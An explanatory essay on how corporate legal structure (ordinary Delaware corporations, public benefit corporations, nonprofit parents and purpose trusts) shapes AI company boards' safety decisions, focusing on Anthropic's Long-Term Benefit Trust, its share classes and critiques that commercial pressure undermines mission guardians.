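# How corporate structure affects the decisions of AI company boards and the judgments of their investors

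## What directors owe under each legal form

A company's legal structure determines who chooses its directors and whose interests they must serve. Under the default rules, which most businesses keep, investors choose the directors and the directors work for investors. Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence have departed from these rules. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust can elect most of the board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit business. The trust and the foundation are both mission guardians, meaning bodies that investors do not choose and that can put the company's mission above investors' wishes. Both businesses are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests.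 OpenAI completed its conversion to a PBC in October 2025, Fortune (2026) reported.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, traces these arrangements to the founders' doubt that the profit motive could limit the risks of their own products. Some people think the arrangements work, others that commercial pressure defeats them, and others that they can harm both investors and the mission. The underlying question is whether the legal form changes what a board may do, must do, or will do when safety costs money.

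### Shares, votes and the board

A share is a portion of a company's ownership, and it usually carries a claim on profits and one vote in the election of directors. The directors, who together form the board, choose the chief executive and approve the largest decisions, but leave daily operations to managers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes three things that tie directors to stockholders by default: stockholders elect and can remove them, stockholders can hold them to their legal duties, and companies often pay them in shares.

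A company that wants to sell shares to the public must give buyers a prospectus, which describes its business, finances, risks and who controls it. A buyer can learn from the prospectus whether the directors have promised to serve anyone besides stockholders. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a registration statement, which the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews. Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement in 2026, before setting the price or number of shares.

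Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty to the company and those it is run for. The duty of care requires them to find out the relevant facts before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. A large share of big American companies incorporate in Delaware, where a specialist court, the Court of Chancery, hears disputes about these duties. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, a judgment of that court, Cook (2026) restated the distinction between the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, and the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when somebody sues. The standard of review is often much more lenient.

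For most decisions, that test is the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no personal stake. The rule covers honest mistakes and bad outcomes (Kennedys, *Reinforcing the shield*, 2026). A plaintiff alleging carelessness must show gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Courts are stricter in two situations. When control of a company changes hands, they apply "enhanced scrutiny" and ask whether the directors acted reasonably. When a conflict of interest affects the decision, they may require proof that both the process and the price were fair, although a 2025 Delaware law created safe harbours for some conflicted deals (Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, 2026).

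The rule gives boards a lot of discretion. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) upheld the dismissal of the chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. The chief executive had proved at trial that he was good at running the business, but three outside directors had found him unwilling to accept oversight. They had also heard rumours that his lieutenants were planning a staff walkout and customer boycott like the one in 2014, which had cost the chain hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Laster accepted that the chain's commercial performance had played no part in the firing, but held that directors can consider more than performance.

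### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical company has finished an AI model and could sell it tomorrow. Its safety team asks for three more months of testing, which would cost $3 billion in lost sales. If the company releases the model now, there is a 5% chance that the model will cause $100 billion of harm to people outside the company. The extra testing would reduce that chance to 1%. If the harm occurred, the company would also lose $10 billion in lost customers and repairs.

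Cutting the chance of a $100 billion harm to outsiders by four percentage points reduces their expected loss (probability times amount) by $4 billion. The same cut in the chance of the company's own $10 billion loss reduces stockholders' expected loss by $0.4 billion.

| Expected effect of the delay, $ billion | Stockholders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | −3.0 | 0 |
| Harm avoided | +0.4 | +4.0 |
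| Net | −2.6 | +4.0 |

The delay is worth $1.4 billion to everyone combined, but it isn't worthwhile for stockholders alone, because the company would bear only a tenth of the harm. It would have to bear three-quarters of the harm for the delay to make sense for them. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality.

### The ordinary corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. They may consider other people's interests only as a means to benefit the stockholders. A recent suit against Meta made this clear. Most of Meta's investors own shares across the whole economy, so James McRitchie, a stockholder, argued that directors who let Meta profit by harming the economy were harming their own stockholders. Laster (2024) dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors serve stockholders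 as investors in that one company, whatever else those investors own.

Laster acknowledged that this leaves outsiders exposed. He described a factory whose owners choose a cheaper and dirtier process, keep all of the extra profit and bear only a small part of the pollution. But he thought regulation would have to address the problem rather than corporate law, because companies that dislike Delaware's rules can incorporate in another state.

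By that standard of conduct, the board in the example ought to release the model. A court is very unlikely to require this if the directors have a reason for delay that relates to stockholders' interests, such as the risk that a disaster might lead to a ban on the product or permanently ruin the company's reputation. If the directors honestly estimate the company's own exposure at $80 billion instead of $10 billion, the delay saves stockholders $3.2 billion at a cost of $3 billion, and no judge will redo that calculation.

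Lawyers disagree about whether a board may choose the delay for the public's sake if it records in its minutes both that reason and the $2.6 billion stockholders will lose. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Laster quotes at length, wrote that directors must treat stockholder welfare as their sole end, within the limits of their discretion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a reply to the Meta ruling, accepts that no court can compel a board to spare outsiders but argues that a board may choose to, subject to stockholders' votes rather than review by judges. It bases this largely on practice, since boards already adjust their strategy to suit founders and large diversified funds, and courts let them.

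That is good evidence of what courts tolerate, but weaker evidence that a board could openly make a gift to strangers. In a 2010 case, directors of the classified-advertising site craigslist cited its community mission to justify a defence against a minority investor, and the court struck the defence down. A careful lawyer would advise an ordinary board to delay if it wants to, and to record reasons based on trust, regulation and long-term value.

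Founders can also limit directors' discretion in advance. Laster noted that a charter may restrict the company to a narrow purpose, such as businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, and that a plaintiff could then ask a court to declare void any act that violates the restriction. In principle, this constrains directors more than anything in the PBC statute does.

No Delaware board may break the law for profit, so if a regulation required three months of testing, the company in the example would have to do it whatever its legal form. Boards must also make a good-faith effort to oversee the main dangers in the business, which lawyers call the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. In 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a Chancery judge, let Boeing's stockholders sue over two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, on the ground that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up its own system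 for monitoring safety. According to Fortune (2021), she called the passengers and their families the primary victims, but the suit concerned "another set of victims," the company and its stockholders, who had lost billions.

The second attempt failed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Stockholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of warnings and set production targets that put profit over safety. Zurn dismissed the case in an opinion that the Delaware Courts issued on 13 August 2026. Directors are liable only if they knew that they were not doing their duty. She also distinguished compliance with the law from business risk, which directors have wide freedom to weigh. Boeing's own lawyers, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), emphasise in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight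 Liability* that the board's steady supply of safety reports counted in its favour. Business Law Today's *Current Month (August 2026)* (2026) highlights that Zurn would not infer that the board knew its targets were unsafe from its awareness of general safety risks. A board that receives the safety team's 5% estimate, discusses it properly and releases the model anyway therefore seems to face little risk of liability under this doctrine, so long as no law forbids the release.

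### The public benefit corporation

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which can be a good effect on people other than stockholders or the reduction of a bad one. Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. It does not rank the three.

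Section 365 also contains a generous safe harbour. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company, even very valuable ones, does not by itself make a director conflicted. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith under the rules that let companies shield directors from paying damages, unless the charter provides otherwise.

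Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the company's performance, and an assessment of that performance. The company does not have to publish the report or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Section 367 limits who may sue to enforce the balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a private PBC worth $300 billion, plaintiffs would need $6 billion of stock, but if the company listed its shares, $2 million would be enough. A listing may add to the commercial pressure on a board, but it also allows much smaller shareholders who care about the mission to sue.

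Only stockholders can sue directors for neglecting the company's mission, and they have the least financial reason to object to a profitable release. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the mission, so the public cannot sue even if the company's charter promises to benefit humanity.

No court gave direct guidance on any of this for more than a decade before Cook's decision in July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, which had less than the $17 million in cash that its debt agreements required. Two investment funds, which already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered $20 million on terms that would also let them convert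 nearly $109 million of debt into shares at a little over $2 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. The funds would end up with nearly 85% of the company. The board handed the decision to three directors with no stake in the deal. Holders of more than half the stock objected in writing and asked for a vote, but the three directors approved the deal without one.

Other investors sued, and Cook dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had conceded that the three directors were disinterested and admitted having no facts to show gross negligence. The deal was not "waste" either, because under Delaware law that requires the company to get practically nothing in return. The plaintiffs' remaining complaint was that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer. Cook found this insufficient even under the stricter of the two tests he considered, because PBC directors have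 to inform themselves about three interests and the plaintiffs had alleged a failure on only one. The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, but they had not put that in their complaint or used their right to request the company's records, so Cook did not have to decide whether it was true.

Simmerman and colleagues, whose law firm helped design Anthropic's trust, read the ruling as giving PBC boards significant protection and flexibility. That seems right, and the ruling protects directors who favour profit as much as those who favour the mission.

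In the example, the PBC board can write down that stockholders will lose $2.6 billion, that outsiders will gain $4 billion, and that the company will wait. An ordinary board could not safely write this. The PBC directors could also release the model if they studied the safety team's estimate and decided that $2.6 billion was too much to ask of investors, because they would still have balanced the interests. They would be at risk if they never asked about the danger to outsiders. A PBC board must look into that danger for the outsiders' own sake, while an ordinary board must do so only as far as the danger threatens the company. Even if a PBC board failed to do this, only stockholders could sue, and they would probably have to settle for a court order, since they could rarely collect damages from the directors.

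### The nonprofit parent

A nonprofit can earn money but cannot pay out its profits to insiders. Its directors owe care and loyalty to the charitable purpose in its founding documents, and it has no stockholders whose financial interests they must weigh against that purpose.

Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who can investigate a charity, take its directors to court and oppose a transfer of its assets on bad terms. As with a PBC, members of the public generally cannot sue, but the attorney general acts on their behalf, and the PBC statute provides no such official. An attorney general has many charities to watch, however, and may decide to leave one alone. Nonprofits also file public documents with the tax authorities every year, which a PBC need not do. When the programmer Simon Willison looked for Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's filings, he had to rely on charter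 documents that someone else had obtained from Delaware (Willison, 2026). Section 363 of the PBC statute also bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC, which rules out one way a business could absorb a charity.

When a charity sits above an AI company, the decision about the model normally belongs to the company's board, whose directors owe the duties set by the company's legal form. The charity can choose and remove those directors. In doing so, the charity's directors must ask what serves the charity's purpose. If that purpose is to protect people from dangerous AI, $4 billion of avoided harm weighs heavily. Money still matters to them, because the delay would cost a charity with a quarter of the shares $0.65 billion, which it could have spent on that purpose.

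The other investors might complain that the charity was spending their money on its mission. An old oil case, retold on CLS Blue Sky Blog, is relevant. The Sinclair oil company made its Venezuelan subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, which left the subsidiary short of money for projects elsewhere. Delaware's Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to the dividends because every share received the same amount. It applied the strict fairness test when Sinclair cancelled a contractual obligation to the subsidiary, since only Sinclair gained from that. A safety delay costs every share the same amount, which suggests that the more lenient business judgment rule would apply. A minority investor would reply, with some force, that the charity benefits from the sacrifice in a way the other owners do not.

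### Purpose trusts and unequal votes

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can take them to court. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead. Delaware permits such trusts by statute, but someone must still be able to hold the trustees to the purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted Anthropic's arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can do so, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Investors can therefore help police the trustees who are supposed to restrain them, while the public again has no such power.

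A trust of this sort acts through the shares it owns. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors but carries only a very small financial claim. In the example, the trustees would choose directors who decide whether to release the model, rather than decide it themselves. Those directors owe the same balancing duty as any other PBC director.

Founders have long used unequal votes to similar effect. Meta's publicly traded shares carry one vote each and its insiders' shares carry ten. When McRitchie sued, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company's equity and controlled an outright majority of the votes. At ten to one, someone who holds all the ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else with just over one-eleventh of the total shares, about 9.1%. Unequal votes don't change the directors' duties. A founder can use them to hold out for safety against investors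 or to ignore investors who care about it. In the example, a founder with 13.6% of the shares would personally lose about $350 million from the delay, while a trustee with no economic stake would lose nothing.

### Where the business judgment rule stops

When a board decides whether to release a model, the business judgment rule makes the company's legal form matter much less than its founding documents suggest. An ordinary corporation's board can delay the release by citing long-term value, and a public benefit corporation's board can approve it after weighing the harm. Courts usually give a charity's directors similar latitude in how they serve its purpose, but the directors must still serve it.

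The legal form could still affect decisions by changing what directors believe the law requires. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies to AI companies a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that boards pursue profit partly because directors mistakenly think the law obliges them to. If they are right, the PBC statute might lead directors to approve decisions they would otherwise have felt obliged to refuse, even though the business judgment rule would have protected those decisions anyway.

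The legal forms also differ when a company is sold. Since the 1986 Revlon case, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control of it have had to seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. If one bidder for the invented company offered $2.6 billion more but intended to release the model at once, while another would finish the testing, an ordinary board would have to favour the higher bid. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict their duty to balance, so they could accept the lower bid to protect the people at risk. He left open whether judges should apply a form of enhanced scrutiny to such a sale and ask if the directors' balance fell outside the range of reasonableness. If they do, a judge would have to examine how the directors weighed the mission against the money, which Cook did not need to do for MPower.

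## Anthropic's trust and the case for independent directors

Courts give boards wide latitude, so a company's choices about a dangerous model depend heavily on who its directors are and who can replace them. Anthropic's founders accepted that a PBC's directors may weigh harm to outsiders, but doubted that this permission would be enough while investors still chose the directors. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board and has no economic stake in the company.

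### The designers' argument

Anthropic's case for the trust starts with who can bargain with a company. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand better terms or walk away, but the general public has no contract to renegotiate. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer from a risk they never agreed to take. Regulation normally deals with harms like this, but when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that AI was moving too fast for laws and social norms to keep up. It expected unusually large effects on outsiders, and it thought the default rules of corporate governance serve the public worse as those effects grow.

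Directors have little reason to make up the difference, since they answer to stockholders and often own shares themselves. In the invented example of a three-month testing delay, a director who owned 0.01% of the company would lose $260,000 and gain nothing from sparing outsiders $4 billion of harm. Even at a PBC, investors could vote the director out for supporting the delay.

The designers therefore created what Anthropic calls "a different kind of stockholder". Investors can still sue the directors the trustees choose, but those directors don't depend on investors for their seats.

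The sale of Twitter, an example used by Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the usual rules. In 2022 Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share, about $44 billion, and the board accepted. When Musk tried to back out, the company sued to make him complete the purchase. The Revlon case required the directors to seek the best price. Users and employees also had a stake in who owned the platform, but the board could not turn down the money for their sake. The board of a public benefit corporation could have weighed those interests, and directors elected by a trust would have had less to fear from disappointed investors.

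Anthropic wanted the trust for rare, extreme decisions, and the designers did not expect trustees to second-guess ordinary commercial choices. For example, the trustees could make sure that executives have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reaches the market first. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believe that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Anthropic also thinks that profit and public benefit usually align.

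The argument is incomplete because a person with no stake in a company has no financial reason to rush a release, but also none to study it carefully. The designers tried to address this with one-year terms, so that trustees regularly reassess one another, and with rights to information. They also assumed that directors pay attention to whoever can replace them, which anyone who worries about investor-elected boards already believes. A sceptic who thinks that directors ignore their electors should expect little from the trust, but also see less need for it.

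### How the trust got its seats

Anthropic's Series A funding documents in 2021 provided for a precursor to the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company tested the legal design and looked for trustees. It replaced the committee with the trust when it closed its Series C round.

Morley and colleagues describe a gradual transfer of power. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years in any event. The slow start gave the company time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. Anthropic also thought that young companies work better with fewer people to consult, and that their effects on the rest of society grow as they mature. At the same time, it gave its newer investors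 a board seat.

The board later grew to seven seats. The trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a report on the company's final prospectus. But Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reviewed each board seat. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the others for more than four months, although the trustees could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

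### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's public offering closed on 20 November 2026. Anthropic and existing stockholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers received Class A stock, one of five classes that separate ownership from control. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, and on Zinner's account of the final prospectus.

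| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
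| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

General votes cover matters put to all stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single share is enough to win any general vote. Even if every Class A holder opposed the founders' candidate, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic told buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Anthropic no longer reserves a board seat for investors.

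The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which ordinary stockholders cast. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes split the same way, and the proposal passes.

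Meta's ten-vote shares give control only to someone who owns a fair amount of its stock, whereas the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic's founders would have found it hard to keep control with shares like Meta's, because The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2%. Anthropic's leaders never had extra votes before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

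Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, but Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. A founder may also keep influence over some of the donated stock. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to filing exhibits reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

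A founder can lose membership of the LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, among other grounds, according to a Reuters story on the draft filing, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The founders' Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. After the Class F share disappears, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. According to another Reuters story, carried by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*, companies once favoured staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. A buyer who wins one year's election can replace only about a third of the directors.

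The largest outside owners have no general votes either. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, and that both hold Class N shares, which generally gain votes only if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. The two companies can't elect or remove anyone, but they may influence Anthropic in other ways because they supply its computing power.

### What the trustees can see and do

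The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic issued its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. In July 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

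Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as the directors of many nonprofit hospitals do. They now do this by majority vote, and a trustee can serve any number of one-year terms. Under the 2023 rules they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a trustee. Zinner reports that they must now give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee.

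Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, so an executive may sit on the committee that hears about new trustees.

Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. She and her brother hold two of the three seats decided by the founders' vote, and the draft filing did not name the third director. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and one of the trust's directors, is the lead independent director. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. Since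 the trust has a majority of only one, whoever gives that approval has some power over the majority.

According to the S-1, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the agreement that Morley and colleagues describe, they can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or because the cost or effort would be clearly unreasonable.

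Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. In the pre-listing certificate, loops found that these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. There is less evidence that the trust can request outside review of risk reports. *The Filing*, an anonymous post on thesythesis.ai, says it can, but the 2023 accounts by Anthropic and its lawyers mention no such right.

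Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions, whereas loops infers a more indirect power from the certificate. Suppose Anthropic's management wanted to hand a very capable model to another company. The trustees would receive notice and could ask for the safety team's assessment. If they objected and the directors went ahead, the trustees could remove the directors they had elected and choose others, who could vote the transfer down. The new directors would still have to decide for themselves. This process takes time, so it would work much better against a planned transfer than against a decision executives make in an afternoon.

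### Who can override the trust

Anthropic gave stockholders a way to override the trustees from the start. In 2023 it expected the trustees and either the board or the stockholders to agree to most changes in the trust's powers. But "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change those powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained board seats. Morley and colleagues presented these provisions as protecting stockholders against the trustees.

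Neither account gave the percentages. An early critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the worry that stockholders could overrule the trust on terms the public had never seen. Another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes some stockholder thresholds from an earlier version of the company's charter. One route required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. The post leaves open whether this was the mechanism Anthropic had described, and suggests that the trust agreement might contain that mechanism.

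By September 2026 Anthropic had amended the certificate, and loops found no way in the new version for stockholders to overrule the trust. Stockholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which was still private. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed the S-1, Bilanz still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

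Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, but that neither group can do so alone. The S-1's cover page fits this reading, since it gives employees' Class E shares a vote on a few matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections", but it does not set out the override itself.

Mowshowitz's summary does not give the size of the majority or specify whether employees vote separately. If most employees have to approve an override in a separate vote, they can protect the trust from the founders. If their votes are added to the founders' 50.1%, the founders might need only a fairly small number of loyal employees to override the trust.

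The voting rules make it much harder for investors to override the trust. While the Class F share exists, outside investors cannot assemble even a bare majority of general votes without the founders, and Amazon and Google cannot contribute any. Unless the override counts votes on some other basis, investors can't use it on their own. In 2023 it was natural to fear that investors would end the trust when it cost them money, but after the listing the larger concern is that the company's own founders and staff might end it.

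### Do the founders hold the real power?

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only when enough of them have left. Much of the evidence supports this. Founders serve as chief executive and chair, and they decide three board seats and every general vote. They can also appeal to employees if they fall out with the trustees.

They also have a great deal of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. A founder who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion. Stakes this large are hard to reconcile with the reasoning Anthropic gave in 2023, when it wanted people without a financial interest to choose most of the board because people with one might neglect everyone else.

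Anthropic defends the founders' share on different grounds. In the filing, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which amounts to trusting their character and record. Anthropic has some evidence for this, such as its decision not to build image and video generators so that more computing power could go to research and safety. The founders also have to agree among themselves, and Reuters contrasts them with Elon Musk, who was given concentrated power over SpaceX when it went public. But the founders' share mainly protects the company from outside investors, and it offers no protection if the founders themselves become too eager to win a race.

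The trust is supposed to provide that protection, and formally it can. The founders' 50.1% does not count in the election of the trust's four directors. If those four vote to postpone a release, the other three cannot stop them. The board also selects the chief executive, so the same four could replace Dario Amodei. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, the founders cannot undo any of this without help from employees.

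A trustee would still have to think hard before using this power against a founder. If most of the staff sided with the founder, together they could overrule the trust, and the trustees might lose their authority over later, more important decisions. Employees who own stock also have a financial interest, so they are not neutral judges. I expect the trust would be much stronger if the founders were divided or the staff shared the trustees' fears.

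### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

Mowshowitz also criticizes the trust for looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Of the first five trustees, only Shah remains. One of the four who left, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The others were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Zach Robinson, who led the American arm of the charity Effective Ventures; and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global health charity.

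The S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of the four current trustees made a career in it. Stubbs comes closest to a technical background and sits on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. The directors the trust has elected also come mostly from business and government.

Anthropic replies that the trust needs several kinds of knowledge. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it emphasised that trustees have expertise in a wide range of areas, and Daniela Amodei said that he would help the company to anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. This answer is reasonable as far as it goes, because the harms that worried Anthropic in 2023 included economic disruption as well as threats to national security. Anthropic also gave the danger that banks pose to the whole financial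 system as an example of a cost that falls on outsiders, and Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises.

The trustees also choose people rather than decide whether a model is safe. A hospital's trustees can appoint a good chief executive without knowing how to perform heart surgery, but they can rely on medical licences, inspections and long records of patient outcomes. Anthropic created the trust because it thought AI had no comparable laws and norms, so by its own reasoning the trustees have fewer outside standards to use and need more judgment of their own.

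They could hire experts or ask the company's researchers, and their right to information would help. But they have to know which questions to ask, and much of what they learn will come from the company they are meant to check. Narasimhan's experience of running a drug company is useful because drug companies must test for rare harms before they sell anything, but it is a poor substitute for knowing how an AI model might deceive the people testing it. The trustees could answer much of this criticism by giving the vacant fifth seat to someone with that knowledge.

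## The argument that commercial pressure defeats mission structures

A trust can choose most of a company's directors, but the company still needs money, computers and skilled staff, and the people who provide them usually want a profit. Several legal scholars therefore expect the people charged with protecting a company's mission to do too little to protect it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this the standard critique of mission structures.

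An older version of the argument concerns takeovers. Hart and Zingales describe a bidder who offers a premium for a company and plans to run it in a more profitable and more harmful way. Suppose a small shareholder would give up $1,000 to stop the bidder and would gain $50 by selling. If this person's shares have a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth one cent. Most shareholders in that position will sell, even if nearly all of them dislike the result. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

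Guardians who control the board can block such a bidder. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders when the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. Ordinary shareholders who are unhappy can sell and the company carries on, but an unhappy supplier or research team can halt the work.

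### Money that arrives in stages

Venture capital investors usually invest in rounds, so a young company has to return to them for more money as its cash runs down. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, explains that if they refuse to invest again, other investors may take this as a bad sign and refuse too. Even an investor without a board seat could therefore demand a faster release as a condition of funding the next round.

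Suppose that the company in the invented example spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, and that the three-month testing delay would raise this to $3 billion a month. With $40 billion in the bank, it could finish the tests and have $31 billion left. With $8 billion, it would run out of money before the tests ended. The danger to outsiders is the same in both cases, but in the second the board would have to spend much of its meeting discussing whether investors would pay for the delay and whether the company could survive it.

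Weiss shows that even guardians who care only about society would sometimes give in to commercial pressure. In his example, an investor threatens to withdraw unless a company immediately releases its only product. That leaves no time to build a safety feature that would add 10 units to the product's value to society. If the company closes, society neither gains nor loses.

| Product's value without the feature | Value with the feature | Guardian's choice without the threat | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
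|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

The threat is most effective when the product is already worth releasing, because the guardian then has something to lose by refusing. A guardian can therefore give in without acting in bad faith. Weiss adds that only "fundamentalists" about safety would always resist, and that they would also block products that do more good than harm.

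The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. An investor who lets a company close over a safety feature loses the whole investment, so a guardian willing to take the risk might refuse to give in. But investors can also apply pressure in ways that cost them less, such as offering a lower price in the next round or funding a rival.

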